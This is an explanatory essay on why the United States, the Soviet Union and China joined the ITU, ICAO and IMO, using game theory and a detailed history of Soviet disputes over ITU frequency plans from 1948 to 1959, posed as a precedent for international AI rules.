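# Why Cold War Rivals Joined the ITU, ICAO and IMO, and Whether AI Rivals Would Do the Same

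## The three organisations and when each rival joined

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) are United Nations agencies that set common technical rules for telephone and radio traffic, civil flight and merchant shipping. Almost every state belongs to them. During the Cold War (late 1940s to 1991), the United States and the Soviet Union both came to belong to all three. The People's Republic of China, founded as a communist state in 1949 but at odds with both Moscow and Washington by the 1960s, took its seats in the early 1970s. Over the same decades, the Soviet Union stayed out of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

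People who want rival powers to agree on rules for artificial intelligence often cite the ITU, ICAO and IMO as precedents. They reason that if enemies could share rules for radio and aircraft because their systems had to work together, AI rivals might do the same. How far the precedent applies depends on why each state joined, so this section starts with when they joined. The Soviet Union joined ICAO only in 1970, which is the most important date to get right.

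### The ITU and the Telegraph Union before it

A radio transmitter in one country can interfere with reception in another, so the ITU's members divide the usable frequencies among kinds of service (broadcasting, ships, aircraft and so on) and record which station uses which frequency. The ITU's other large task is to make national networks connect. A telephone call from Lagos can reach Lima because Nigeria and Peru use the same number format, which starts with the country code. The ITU updated this format, called E.164, in February 2026, according to *ITU updates global telephone numbering standard to reflect evolving services* (2026) by the digital-policy project CADE.

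E.164 is a recommendation and not legally binding, but operators follow it because their calls would not connect otherwise. The Radio Regulations, which govern frequencies, are a treaty that binds the states that accept it. Conferences of member states revise them, and the next one meets in Shanghai in 2027, according to ITU's *Connecting the world and beyond*. The union already separated binding regulations from voluntary recommendations after the Second World War, according to the United Nations' *The International Telecommunication Union*, a chapter of the UN yearbook for 1947–48. Government conferences drafted the regulations, which were annexed to the union's convention, and standing committees of experts studied technical questions and issued recommendations. In 1947 the members, meeting in Atlantic City, added a frequency registration board of eleven people who were to serve "as custodians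 of an international public trust" and not as national delegates.

Each ITU member state has one vote. More than a thousand companies and universities also take part in the ITU's work, but they do not vote on its treaties. ITU's *Member States* lists Ukraine and Belarus separately from 7 May 1947, when both were Soviet republics, so Moscow could count on three votes in the ITU during the Cold War. In ICAO and the IMO, the two countries got their own seats only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

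The ITU is also by far the oldest of the three bodies. Twenty states, including Russia, founded its predecessor, the International Telegraph Union, in Paris on 17 May 1865. Balbi and Fickers's *The ITU as Actor, Arena, and Antenna of Techno-Diplomacy*, drawing on work by Marsha Siefert, reports that Russia wanted to regain its standing as a great power, used the union to pursue its aims, and largely achieved them. The union held its 1875 conference in St Petersburg, and the convention it produced there remained the basic treaty of international telegraphy until 1932.

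The United States did not join the Telegraph Union because its members were state telegraph administrations, and private companies owned the American lines. Britain had been in a similar position until the Post Office took over the British telegraphs in 1870, and Britain joined in February 1871. The American government did not take over the American lines.

The United States joined through radio. In 1906, in Berlin, 27 states signed a separate radiotelegraph convention that obliged ships and coast stations to accept each other's messages, and 21 of them extended the duty to messages between ships. The ITU's list dates American membership from 1 July 1908, the day that convention took effect, and gives the same date for Canada, Mexico and Monaco. The entry therefore almost certainly refers to the radio union, not the Telegraph Union. Balbi and Fickers describe the country as still outside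 the Telegraph Union in the 1920s, when the American journalist Walter S. Rogers tried and failed to set up a new worldwide body for cables and radio, the Universal Electrical Communication Union. Washington nonetheless hosted the radio conference of 1927, which suggests that the government was content to stay out of the Telegraph Union but unwilling to be absent when its ships' and broadcasters' frequencies were at stake. The Madrid conference of 1932 merged the telegraph and radio unions, and the ITU began work under its present name on 1 January 1934, almost seventy years after the Telegraph Union was founded in Paris.

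Balbi and Fickers divide the ITU's history since 1947 roughly into an American period, which lasted until the early 2000s, and a more recent one in which China and other large developing countries have gained influence. They present this division as preliminary and expect historians to dispute it. If it is even approximately right, the United States had the most influence in the ITU throughout the Cold War, and the Soviet Union remained a member anyway.

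### ICAO

The Convention on International Civil Aviation, or Chicago Convention, established ICAO. Representatives of 54 nations met in Chicago in late 1944 at the invitation of the United States, and 52 states signed the text on 7 December, according to ICAO's chronology. The convention replaced the Paris agreement of 1919, which European governments had led, and the Havana agreement of 1928, which the United States and twenty other states of the Western Hemisphere had signed. A provisional body did ICAO's work until 26 states had ratified the new treaty, which came into force on 4 April 1947.

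ICAO mostly produces Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs), technical rules in annexes to the convention. A Council of 36 states adopts them. The Assembly, in which each of the 193 members has one vote, elects the Council, so a state without a Council seat has only an indirect say over the rules. Recommended practices are advice, while a standard applies to each member unless that member's government formally notifies ICAO that its own practice differs.

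The Council adopted its first five sets of rules in 1948. They covered the licensing of pilots and other personnel, the rules of the air, weather codes, charts, and the units of measurement used in communications between aircraft and ground stations. By the early 1950s it had added rules on registration marks, air traffic services, search and rescue, accident inquiries and aerodromes, among other things. The spelling alphabet that begins Alfa, Bravo, Charlie reached its final form in 1956, and the ITU, the IMO and NATO all adopted it. By the time a state joined in 1970, other governments had already written the main body of the rules.

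### The IMO

Shipping was the last of the three fields to get a permanent organisation, though states had been making treaties on safety at sea since the middle of the nineteenth century. IMO's *Convention on the International Maritime Organization* attributes the delay to the shipping industry's suspicion that any such body would want to control its activities and limit its commercial freedom. A conference in Geneva adopted a convention on 6 March 1948, but it came into force only on 17 March 1958, when acceptances by Japan and Egypt brought the total to the number required. The organisation was called the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO) until 1982.

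The old suspicion appears in the declarations that governments attached when they joined, which are listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the International Maritime Organization*. Denmark, Norway, Finland and Greece all wrote that they might withdraw if the organisation moved from technical and nautical matters into commercial ones. Poland, a communist state, did not threaten to leave, but it shared the capitalist shipowning countries' view of the organisation's scope, declaring in 1960 that it should make its contribution in technical and nautical work.

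The IMO works mainly through separate treaties. Governments negotiate a convention there, and each then decides whether to ratify it. According to IMO's short history, the organisation's first task was a new version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which delegates adopted in 1960. Later conventions cover pollution from ships and crew training. Membership alone therefore commits a state to rather little, because a member is not bound by a convention it has not ratified.

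All IMO members have a vote in the Assembly, which normally meets every two years. A 40-member Council handles business between sessions, and ten of its seats go to the states with the largest interest in providing shipping services. IMO's *Council Members* lists China and the United States among those ten for 2026–27.

### Dates of entry

The table gives the date each state's membership took effect. For the People's Republic of China, it gives the date its government took up or recognised the membership.

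| | United States | Soviet Union (later Russia) | People's Republic of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | 1 July 1908 (radio union) | 1 January 1866 (as the Russian Empire) | May–June 1972 |
| ICAO | 4 April 1947 | 14 November 1970 | 15 February 1974 |
| IMO (IMCO until 1982) | 17 March 1958 | 24 December 1958 | 1 March 1973 |

The United States joined the aviation and shipping organisations by a simple route. U.S. Statutes at Large's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1947) records that the Senate approved the Chicago Convention in July 1946 and that the government deposited its ratification on 9 August. Membership began when the treaty came into force the following April. The United States signed the shipping convention on the day it was adopted and ratified it in 1950, but the convention took effect only almost eight years later, once enough other countries had joined.

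The United Nations Treaty Series' *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1971) records the Soviet Union's entry into ICAO. Moscow deposited its instrument on 15 October 1970, with effect from 14 November, and did so in Washington because the United States government keeps the treaty's records. It attached two complaints, about the convention's outdated references to protectorates and mandates and about clauses that shut some states out. The Soviet Union joined IMCO much earlier. It had not signed the Geneva text in 1948, but it accepted the convention on 24 December 1958, some weeks before the first Assembly opened in January 1959.

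The Chinese column needs more care because the organisations' own lists use older dates. The ITU lists China as a member from 1 September 1920, and ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* lists a Chinese ratification on 20 February 1946. Earlier Chinese governments took both steps. After the communists won the mainland in 1949, the defeated government, the Republic of China, carried on from Taiwan and continued to represent China in the United Nations until 1971, when the General Assembly gave the seat to Beijing. The technical agencies followed one by one. ITU's index of Council resolutions lists one on the "Representation of China" from the May and June 1972 session, and the Government of China (2026) dates the "restoration of its lawful seat" to that year.

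Beijing treated China's earlier commitments to the other two bodies differently. In its letter of 15 February 1974 to ICAO, it recognised the 1946 ratification as China's own. But when it accepted the IMCO convention on 1 March 1973, it declared Taiwan's earlier acceptance "illegal and null and void" (*Convention on the Intergovernmental Maritime Consultative Organization*, United Nations Treaty Series, 1973). The most likely reason is that the 1946 ratification predated the People's Republic, whereas Taiwan's acceptance dated from 1958, when Beijing regarded itself as China's only government.

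This limits what readers can infer from the table. The three Chinese dates fall within two years of one another and follow a UN vote, so they are poor evidence of how much China needed common rules for radio, aircraft or ships in any particular year. The Soviet Union inherited its ITU membership, although it chose to keep it. Its decisions to join ICAO and the IMO came twelve years apart.

Four of the Soviet Union's allies joined ICAO before it did. Poland ratified the Chicago Convention in April 1945, and Romania (1965), Bulgaria (1967) and Hungary (1969) joined later, so a ban observed by the whole Eastern bloc does not explain why the Soviet Union stayed out. In shipping the order was reversed, and the Soviet Union accepted the IMCO convention before any of those four.

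Today the differences in membership have mostly vanished. The ITU has 194 member states and ICAO 193, while the IMO's *Member States, IGOs and NGOs* lists 176. According to the ITU's list and the Dutch database's, nineteen states belong to the ITU but not the IMO, and all of them except Micronesia are landlocked. Many other landlocked states have joined the IMO, Kyrgyzstan as recently as 2024, but nearly all the states that remain outside it are those with the least shipping at stake.

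Near-universal membership came late, however, and the Soviet Union stayed out of ICAO for the organisation's first 23 years. During that time it remained in the ITU, joined IMCO almost at once and refused to join the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Neither a general wish to cooperate with the West nor a general refusal to do so explains these choices. Its absence from ICAO is the hard one to explain, because aircraft crossing borders would seem to need common rules at least as much as ships entering foreign ports.

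## When staying out costs more than joining

Aircraft that cross borders need common rules, but "need" covers several situations that give rivals different reasons to join an organisation. Political scientists drew the main distinction in the 1980s with two small games. In each game, two states choose at the same time, and a pair of numbers shows what each one gets, with higher numbers being better.

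### Two games

Suppose two states, West and East, have to pick a technical rule, A or B, for equipment that links them. West already builds to rule A and East to rule B, so each would prefer the other to convert. Each cell lists West's payoff first.

| | East uses rule A | East uses rule B |
|---|---|---|
| West uses rule A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| West uses rule B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Suppose both states have settled on rule A. East gets 2 and would have liked 3, but if it goes back to rule B alone, it gets nothing. West is in the same position if both have settled on B. So neither side gains by leaving an agreed rule, even one it dislikes. This is a coordination problem, in which the states may disagree over which rule to share but both want to share one.

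They also have a strong reason to talk. If they cannot talk, the only stable pattern that treats them alike is for West to pick A three times in five and East to pick B three times in five. They then fail to match 52% of the time and average 1.2 each, less than the 2 that either side gets from agreeing on the option it likes less.

Now suppose the question is whether to limit a weapon.

| | East holds back | East builds |
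|---|---|---|
| West holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| West builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both sides hold back, each gets 3. But if West holds back, East gets 4 by building, and if West builds, East gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. East therefore does better by building, whatever West does, and the same is true for West. So both build and get 2 each, although both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this cooperation problem the prisoner's dilemma.

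Arthur Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, argued that coordination and collaboration problems call for different kinds of agreement. A coordination agreement is self-enforcing, by which he meant that if a state departs from the rule, its own departure immediately leaves it worse off, without anyone having to punish it. Such a state has little reason to hide what it is doing. It departs openly, accepting some loss, to push the others towards the rule it prefers. Stein's *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), which reprints the article with small changes, contrasts this with arms control, where each side would like to cheat in secret. An arms treaty therefore has to define cheating and provide ways of detecting it, while an agreement on a common rail gauge does not.

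Duncan Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, complained that scholars had come to treat the prisoner's dilemma as the one problem of international cooperation. He compared the two games with more states, more rounds and unequal power, and concluded that their solutions differ in how much they require institutions, how stable they are and how easily they adapt. The small game above suggests why a stable rule might be hard to adapt. If no state gains by abandoning a rule on its own, none gains by switching to a better rule on its own either, so a mediocre standard can last a long time.

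James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected to sorting issues by the game they resemble, a practice in which the choice of telecommunications standards was a stock example of coordination. In his view, states usually have to bargain over the terms of an agreement and then enforce them. Expecting a long relationship makes the terms easier to enforce but harder to agree on, since a state that expects to live with a rule for decades has more to gain by holding out for a better one. A state could therefore stay out of an organisation as a bargaining move, even if it has a use for the rules.

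### Who gets the better rule

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Stephen Krasner thought states mostly fought over the seemingly minor difference between 3 and 2 in the table. He used the idea of a Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which no state can gain unless another loses. Both agreements in the coordination game lie on that frontier, so institutional design can't make West and East agree on one of them, and Krasner argued that power decides which one they adopt.

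He supported this by comparing several areas of communications. When states cared only about avoiding a bad result, as he thought they did over the radio spectrum before the 1970s and telecommunications before the 1980s, they set up common arrangements with little conflict. New technology then changed which states had power and what they wanted, and they began to quarrel over distribution. Where states disagreed on basic principles and power was very unequal, no common arrangement formed. His clearest examples were radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing other countries from satellites), where the stronger states did as they pleased.

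For the Cold War cases, that last finding implies that a shared interest in common rules may not be enough if one side can manage alone. Robert Keohane, who had developed much of the theory that Krasner was attacking, replied in *Stephen Krasner* (2010) that the dispute was one of emphasis. Krasner admitted that his argument was logically consistent with that of Keohane and his allies. They explained why institutions exist, while he explained why some members get more from them than others.

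The form of a rule can also favor the powerful. Stein imagined two cars meeting at a crossroads. A rule that Cadillacs go before Volkswagens favors the same driver every time, while a rule that the car on the right goes first spreads the advantage around. He called the first kind of rule "coordination for the powerful", and states that arrive after others have settled the rules usually face this kind. East can accept rule A and get 2, or stay out and get nothing, so its preference for rule B no longer counts for much.

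All of this assumes that each state looks mainly at its own payoff. Stein considered a rival that wants only to be ahead, and found that it shares no common interest with its opponent. In the coordination game, if only the gap between their payoffs counts, matching on rule A is worth +1 to West and −1 to East, matching on rule B is worth the reverse, and failing to match is worth 0 to both. East would rather have no connection than accept rule A, and West would rather have none than accept rule B, so each keeps its own rule and the link never works.

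Few governments are that single-minded. Suppose East subtracts some fraction of West's payoff from its own. Under rule A, East then gets 2 minus 3 times that fraction, which is above zero if the fraction is less than two-thirds. So a state can dislike its rival's gains quite a lot and still accept the rival's standard. How much the Soviet Union minded American gains probably varied by field and decade, and there is no good way to measure it.

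### Matching, interference and permission

The word "interoperability", meaning that systems from different makers can work together, covers three needs that put quite different pressure on an outsider.

Some equipment has to match to work together. Railway wheels have to fit the track, and a telephone exchange has to recognise the number that a foreign exchange passes to it. Stein's example was the common rail gauge of Western Europe. An outsider loses only the traffic it wanted to exchange with members, and members lose that traffic too.

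Radio is different because its waves cross borders whether or not the two governments want to exchange anything, so transmissions have to avoid each other. A state outside the ITU can transmit as it likes, but it has no recognised claim when someone else's signal interferes with its own. Its transmissions can also spoil reception for members, so they have their own reason to want it inside, which gives a hostile state some bargaining power.

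Stein's account of radio also shows that a coordination problem can turn into a cooperation problem. Countries claimed and registered frequencies within agreed bands, and they tolerated some borrowing of idle frequencies, including by Soviet short-wave stations. This worked until the number of states grew and the bands filled, leaving some newcomers with no frequency to claim. These newcomers preferred causing interference, in the hope that the other broadcaster would give way, to staying off the air. Interference was no longer the worst outcome for them, so the first-come, first-served system had stopped being in their interest.

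Aircraft and ships also need legal permission to enter foreign territory, even when they are technically able to operate there. How much a country loses by staying out depends on what the host government requires, which the two countries can settle in a treaty. They can open an air route between their capitals even if only one of them belongs to ICAO. The loss becomes serious if hosts start to make following the organisation's rules a condition of entry.

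Aviation involves all three needs. Controllers and pilots must understand each other, their radios must keep to separate frequencies, and airlines must obtain rights to fly. Even the matching need may apply to only part of the system. Stein described ICAO's rule that a flight control centre must have enough English speakers on duty for foreign pilots who do not speak the local language. He noted that a pilot who never leaves French airspace is perfectly safe knowing only French. So a country with thousands of domestic pilots could meet the rule by teaching English to a few hundred people, whether or not it was a member.

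### A state with 1,000 units of traffic

Suppose a state has 1,000 units of traffic a year, such as flights, calls or cargoes, and some of them cross the boundary of its bloc. If it stays outside the organisation, each crossing costs it an extra 3 because of delays, special permissions or incompatible equipment. Joining costs 100.

Suppose a state has 1,000 units of traffic, joining costs 100, and staying out costs 3 for each unit that crosses. If 2% of the traffic crosses, staying out costs 60, so the state stays out. If 5% crosses, staying out costs 150, so the state joins, even though its politics are the same. The two costs are equal when a little over 3.3% of the traffic crosses.

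The outsider could build a gateway by adapting only the part of its system that meets the foreign one. Soviet railways did something like this at the western frontier, where crews changed the wheel assemblies under carriages instead of relaying the track. Suppose the gateway costs 40 in total and removes the extra cost of crossing.

| Share of traffic that crosses | Stay out, no gateway | Stay out, with gateway | Join | Cheapest |
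|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, no gateway available | 60 | – | 100 | Stay out |
| 5%, no gateway available | 150 | – | 100 | Join |
| 5%, gateway available | 150 | 40 | 100 | Stay out with gateway |

The state that was ready to join at 5% now stays out again, because the gateway saves it 60 compared with joining. It will join only if membership brings other benefits worth more than 60. These might include a vote on future rules, early access to technical information, or the standing that comes with a seat.

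The example leaves out at least two things. One is that the cost of joining grows with the size of the country. If joining means re-equipping the whole domestic system, a state ten times as large might pay 1,000, while a gateway for the same 50 crossings would still cost 40. Large, self-sufficient states would then gain the least from joining and pay the most.

A state may also join because its gateway becomes more expensive as more traffic crosses. Suppose the gateway costs 0.8 for each crossing unit, or the same 40 when 5% of the traffic crosses. At 12.5% it costs 100, as much as joining, and above that share the state joins even without side benefits. Gateways may therefore delay entry without preventing it.

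Economists have studied gateways mostly among firms. Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn defined the term in 1988 as a device or convention that connects separate production systems so that people can use them together, and *The standardized container* applied their definition to freight. A shipping container lets sea, rail and road carriers pass cargo to one another because its dimensions are an international standard. A gateway can therefore require its own agreement, though a much smaller one than adopting a single transport system.

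In *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner (1992) analysed markets in which converters make rival technologies partly compatible. They found that markets without converters often reach inefficient outcomes, but that adding converters can make matters worse. One plausible reason is that a buyer who settles for a converter ignores what everyone else would have gained from a full switch. They also found that a firm with sole control of one technology may want to make conversion costly. The parallel with governments is loose, but members of an organisation could similarly make staying out more costly by refusing an outsider's adapted aircraft or certificates.

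### What to expect from the Cold War cases

If this account is right, self-sufficient states should join late, when their traffic across the boundary grows or hosts tighten the terms of entry. Political thaws alone should matter less. States should stay out longest where a cheap gateway exists. Radio should be the exception. No gateway at the boundary can stop two transmitters from interfering with each other, so even a hostile state should want a place in the body that records frequencies.

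Side benefits can be used to explain away any case where the arithmetic fails to predict a state's decision. If a state joins although its crossing traffic is tiny, one can always say that it valued the prestige enough to make joining worthwhile. That explains nothing without evidence, preferably from before the decision, that the government wanted that benefit. Weighing the cases also requires some idea of what traffic and gateways existed when each state joined, and the membership lists do not provide it.

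The account also implies that a need to match rules does not guarantee restraint. West and East can play both games at once, and agreeing on rule A does not change the payoffs for building weapons. Anyone who wants to use the technical bodies as a model for limiting dangerous technology, including AI, has to explain what would connect the two games.

The threat of expulsion is one possible way to stop East from secretly building weapons. East would lose 2 if West cut it off from the common rule, which is more than the 1 it gains by building them while West holds back. But West would lose 3 by cutting East off, and East knows this, so the threat is hard to believe. Expulsion is more believable in an organisation with many members, who can still connect with one another after one has gone. It is most believable where a single host can turn away a single aircraft or ship with little loss to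 itself. The need for permission may therefore support some enforcement where the need for matching equipment does not. But a host that turns away an unsafe ship is punishing unsafe shipping, and using the same power against an arms programme would be a much bigger step.

### The functionalist alternative

An older school of thought, functionalism, expected far more from technical work. David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political theorist in Britain, argued in *A Working Peace System* (1943) that states should build international bodies around particular tasks, such as running transport. They would hand over authority a piece at a time, without having to settle the question of sovereignty. As people came to rely on these services, their governments would have more to lose from conflict.

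The American political scientist Ernst Haas proposed a more political mechanism. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community, he argued that integrating one sector creates pressure to integrate neighbouring sectors, an effect he called spillover. Officials, firms and trade unions then learn to take their demands to the new institutions, which gives them a stake in extending those institutions.

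Functionalists therefore think the payoffs in the two games can change, because years of working together on rule A could alter what West and East want, including in the arms game. The account based on what states lose by staying out doesn't allow for this, so it would be wrong if functionalists turned out to be right.

The standard objection is that governments decide what counts as technical. They hand over tasks they do not mind losing control of and take them back when the stakes rise. In 1965, Charles de Gaulle kept French ministers away from the European Community's Council in a dispute over farm finance and majority voting. By the mid-1970s, Haas himself was calling theories of regional integration obsolescent. When Denmark, Norway, Finland and Greece joined the IMO, they attached declarations that in effect tried to rule out spillover in advance.

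The dates of entry do not support the functionalists much either. Moscow had belonged to the Telegraph Union and its successor for more than eighty years when ICAO opened, yet it did not join. A functionalist could reply that spillover takes time and that it took effect in 1970, when Moscow did join. But the Soviet Union never joined the IMF or the World Bank, and it joined IMCO without a similar wait. If habits of cooperation drove these decisions, their effect was very uneven.

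## Radio: the Soviet Union stays in the ITU and rejects its frequency plan

The Soviet Union had inherited its ITU seat, but it had reasons to give it up. From 1948 it jammed American broadcasts, which put it at odds with the ITU's treaty, and by 1951 the other members were outvoting it on most of the radio questions it cared about. It stayed anyway, probably because a state benefits from having its frequencies listed in a common record.

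### Why two stations on one frequency both lose

A receiver picks out a station by its frequency, so it cannot separate two stations on the same frequency. The listener hears both programmes together, often with a steady whistle, unless one signal is far stronger than the other. Planners of medium-wave broadcasting have commonly wanted the intended signal to be about thirty times as strong as the interfering one.

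Suppose two equally powerful stations 1,000 kilometres apart share a frequency, and each would reach listeners 500 kilometres away if it had the frequency to itself. If a signal is half as strong at twice the distance, which is a simplification, each station's signal is at least thirty times as strong as the other's only within about 32 kilometres of its own mast. Each station therefore keeps less than half a percent of the area it could have served.

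A could quadruple its power, doubling its signal strength. Its range would grow to about 62 kilometres and B's would fall to about 16. But if B did the same, both ranges would return to 32 kilometres, with each station using four times as much power. Picking separate frequencies in the first place is a coordination problem, but two stations that have settled on the same frequency and refuse to move are in something closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

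Distance does little to prevent interference between shortwave stations, because short waves bounce off the upper atmosphere and can cross continents. Governments used them for foreign broadcasts, long-distance telegraphy, and contact with ships and aircraft, so they all wanted these frequencies, and any of them could disrupt the others' signals.

### How a state registers a frequency

Before the Second World War, governments reported the frequencies they used to the union's office in Berne, which published them in a list. The state that had reported a frequency first had the better claim to it. In 1947, delegates from 78 countries met at Atlantic City and created the International Frequency Registration Board, which was to examine claims as well as record them. According to ITU's *International Radio Conference (Atlantic City, 1947)*, the board's members came from four regions, one of which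 was Eastern Europe and northern Asia.

The steps below follow ITU's *International Frequency Registration Board (IFRB), 1947-1993* and the revised rules of 1959 as described in Henry's *The Final Acts of the Administrative Radio Conference* (1960).

1. A government gives a station a frequency and sends the board a notice with the station's technical details. Under the 1959 rules, the notice has to arrive between ninety days before the station starts using the frequency and thirty days after.
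2. The board tells the other members, who can object.
3. The board checks the notice against the rules, including the table that sets aside each band for particular services, and considers whether the station would disturb others already on record.
4. If the finding is favourable, the board enters the frequency with its date. Governments that start stations later are then supposed to keep clear of it.
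5. If the finding is unfavourable, the board sends the notice back. The government can submit it again if it declares that it has used the frequency for at least sixty days and has received no complaint of harmful interference. The board then looks into how the station has actually used the frequency.

An entry gave governments an agreed answer about which one should change frequency when their stations interfered, but it did not physically stop anyone from transmitting. If a government complained of interference, the board could investigate and recommend a remedy, but it could not impose penalties. Most governments had their own entries to protect, so they had some reason to respect other governments' entries.

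### The new list and the two superpowers

The Atlantic City conference also ordered a new frequency list. The Berne list recorded who had claimed which frequencies, and when. For the new one, engineers would work out how to fit the world's stations into the available bands with as little interference as possible. Many stations would have to change frequency, and the members spent the next four years arguing about which countries' stations would move.

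Short-wave broadcasting came up first, at a conference in Mexico City from October 1948 to April 1949. The conference aimed to end "the anarchy prevalent in high frequency broadcasting", according to *International Telecommunication Union* (1949), a summary in the journal *International Organization*. Fifty of the 69 participating countries approved the plan, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union signed it. Delegates had voted 43 to 1 to let only countries that signed by 15 June help the technical committee finish the work. This direct attempt to penalize staying out did not win over either superpower. The most likely explanation is that every state had one vote in the ITU, and a plan that rations frequencies appeals most to the many states with few transmitters.

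The United States then rejected a plan for Europe. In 1948, European governments agreed in Copenhagen on long- and medium-wave frequencies for their broadcasters, to take effect in March 1950. The United States had not signed, and that month it announced that stations in its occupation zone of Germany would not comply. *International Telecommunication Union* (1950), a later summary in the same journal, reports that an American official in Germany argued that the plan "made no adequate provision for the continuation of the broadcasting services" his government considered essential there. The Americans also complained that the plan's frequencies lay outside the range of ordinary German radio sets. Their zone had been using sixteen frequencies and would now use thirty, some of which the plan had given to other countries. The United States promised to use directional antennas to limit interference.

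Eastern bloc stations moved to their new frequencies. Romania's broadcaster was operating on its Copenhagen frequencies while Radio Luxembourg still announced its old one, according to monitoring notes in the CIA's *Copenhagen Radio Plan*. A second CIA report with the same title records East German radio announcing on 13 March that it would also follow the plan. Despite the American refusal, the plan remained the basis for long- and medium-wave broadcasting from 1950 to 1970, the period covered by *Property rights on a cold war battlefield*.

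### Geneva, 1951

In 1951 the ITU invited 84 states to an extraordinary radio conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 August and was meant to bring the new frequency list into force. Of these, 76 attended and 63 signed the agreement on 3 December, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of the Decisions of the Atlantic City Telecommunication Conferences of 1947* (1952). Four of the thirteen that attended but did not sign had no real objection. The other nine rejected the agreement outright: the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Byelorussia (which held separate seats), Albania, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Romania. Yugoslavia, a communist state that had broken with Moscow in 1948, signed.

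The Soviet Union argued that no station should change frequency until members had approved a complete list for every service and region, and that the work should start from the Berne list of 1939. Most delegations replied that the 1939 list no longer matched real use and that they could not throw away four years of work. Henry (1952) reported the votes in *Extraordinary Administrative Radio Conference (EARC)*.

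| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: treat most of the existing draft lists as nearly ready | 50 | 8 | 3 |
| Ukraine: first find a method for one complete list | 8 | 47 | 6 |
| Soviet Union: no move to the new table before a complete list exists | 14 | 43 | 3 |
| Soviet Union: base the new list on that of 1939 | 9 | 48 | 3 |
| Soviet Union: stop funding the registration board | 9 | 51 | 3 |
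| Soviet Union: bar states from notifying frequencies for stations on foreign soil | 9 | 37 | 15 |
| Final agreement | 53 | 9 | 2 |

Moscow's arguments were better than most of these vote totals suggest. A station that gives up its frequency needs another one, and the conference had no finished plan for short-wave broadcasting or for fixed links between distant points. The proposal to wait for a complete list received 14 votes, at least five of them from outside the Soviet bloc. Egypt kept part of the Soviet idea on stations abroad in a text that delegates adopted by 26 votes to 10, with 25 abstaining. Under that text, the government of the territory where a station stands should normally send in the notice.

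The nine delegations also objected to the plans themselves, and the United Nations report lists their complaints. They argued that the plan for Asia ignored frequencies the Soviet Union was already using in the Caucasus, Central Asia and the Far East. It gave neighbouring countries about 400 assignments on or close to Soviet frequencies. Half of all aviation frequencies went to the "major world air routes", which in their view favoured the airlines of a few countries at the expense of regional and domestic services. They also said that none of the plans took account of the needs of the People's Republic of China, whose seat the government in Taiwan still occupied.

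Some of this was propaganda, but the aviation complaint reflected a real conflict of interest. In 1951 the Soviet Union had a huge domestic air network and few flights beyond its bloc, so a plan that reserved half the channels for long international routes would have served mainly other countries' airlines.

So the nine declared the decisions illegal and carried on as before, registering and using frequencies according to the Berne list and the priority of the original dates. They also refused to contribute to the extra cost of publishing the conference's results. The conference had offered only 80,000 Swiss francs towards that cost, so they probably refused more to protest an agreement they considered illegal than to save money.

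They stayed in the union and said they would raise the matter again at its next general conference, in Buenos Aires, and at the next radio conference. They had also taken part in the work in Geneva, where a Czechoslovak delegate served as one of the conference's vice-chairmen and a Soviet delegate as vice-chairman of the committee that checked credentials.

This fits the prediction that even a hostile state will want a place in the body that records frequencies. The nine delegations were defending priorities that existed only because ITU members had agreed to recognise dates in an ITU list. A state that left would have weakened its claim to those priorities and lost its vote on whatever replaced them. Staying had few drawbacks, because a member could refuse to sign an agreement and keep its seat. As Fearon's argument about bargaining would suggest, the nine also had reason to hold out for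 a better list, which they could do best as members.

The episode fits less well with Krasner's view that states arranged the radio spectrum with little conflict before the 1970s, because each superpower rejected at least two negotiated plans between 1949 and 1951.

Their refusals also made other countries more cautious. Signatories attached 36 reservations to the Geneva agreement, and several kept their options open because some ITU members had said they would not accept it. Two states could now each have a good claim to the same frequency, one under the old list and one under the new arrangements. *Jamming the Stations*, a 1980s law-review article by Schenone, describes a 1957 case in which this seems to have happened. The United States complained of Soviet interference on a frequency it had held since 1953, while the Soviet Union accused the Americans of jamming its station and claimed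 to have used the frequency since 1933. The registration board took up the dispute but never resolved it.

### How the quarrel ended

The next full radio conference met in Geneva from August to December 1959, with 87 countries present and more than 6,000 proposals to consider, according to ITU's *Administrative Radio Conference (Geneva, 1959)*. Dr Joachim of Czechoslovakia chaired the committee on frequency registration, according to ITU's *Summary Record* (1959). Czechoslovakia had voted eight years earlier to cut off the board's funding.

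The delegates combined the 1947 procedure with the stopgap rules of 1951 and replaced the provisional record with a Master International Frequency Register, which opened on 1 May 1961. The conference kept the board and chose eleven members for it. But the rules gave considerable weight to stations' actual use of frequencies, as the Soviet delegation had wanted in 1951. A government whose notice failed the board's examination could still rely on sixty days of use without a complaint. A draft recommendation in ITU's *Documents of the Administrative Radio Conference (CAR‐59)* (1959) called for monitoring so that the published list would "more accurately reflect the actual use" of the spectrum.

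The members also gave up on the hardest part of the plan, short-wave broadcasting. Many of them, evidently including some outside the Soviet bloc, had rejected the board's draft frequency plans. Under the new rules, each government would send the board its schedule for the coming season, and the board would publish the schedules together. This was a much weaker arrangement than the one members had ordered in 1947. Wireless World's *Guide to Broadcasting Stations* (1961) still called the short-wave bands "chaotic" and noted that some countries were ignoring the schedules.

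Moscow accepted the 1959 regulations. Henry does not describe any explicit bargain, and there may not have been one. Most plausibly, the dispute no longer mattered once nobody was trying to move Soviet broadcasters by majority vote.

### Frequencies for space, 1963

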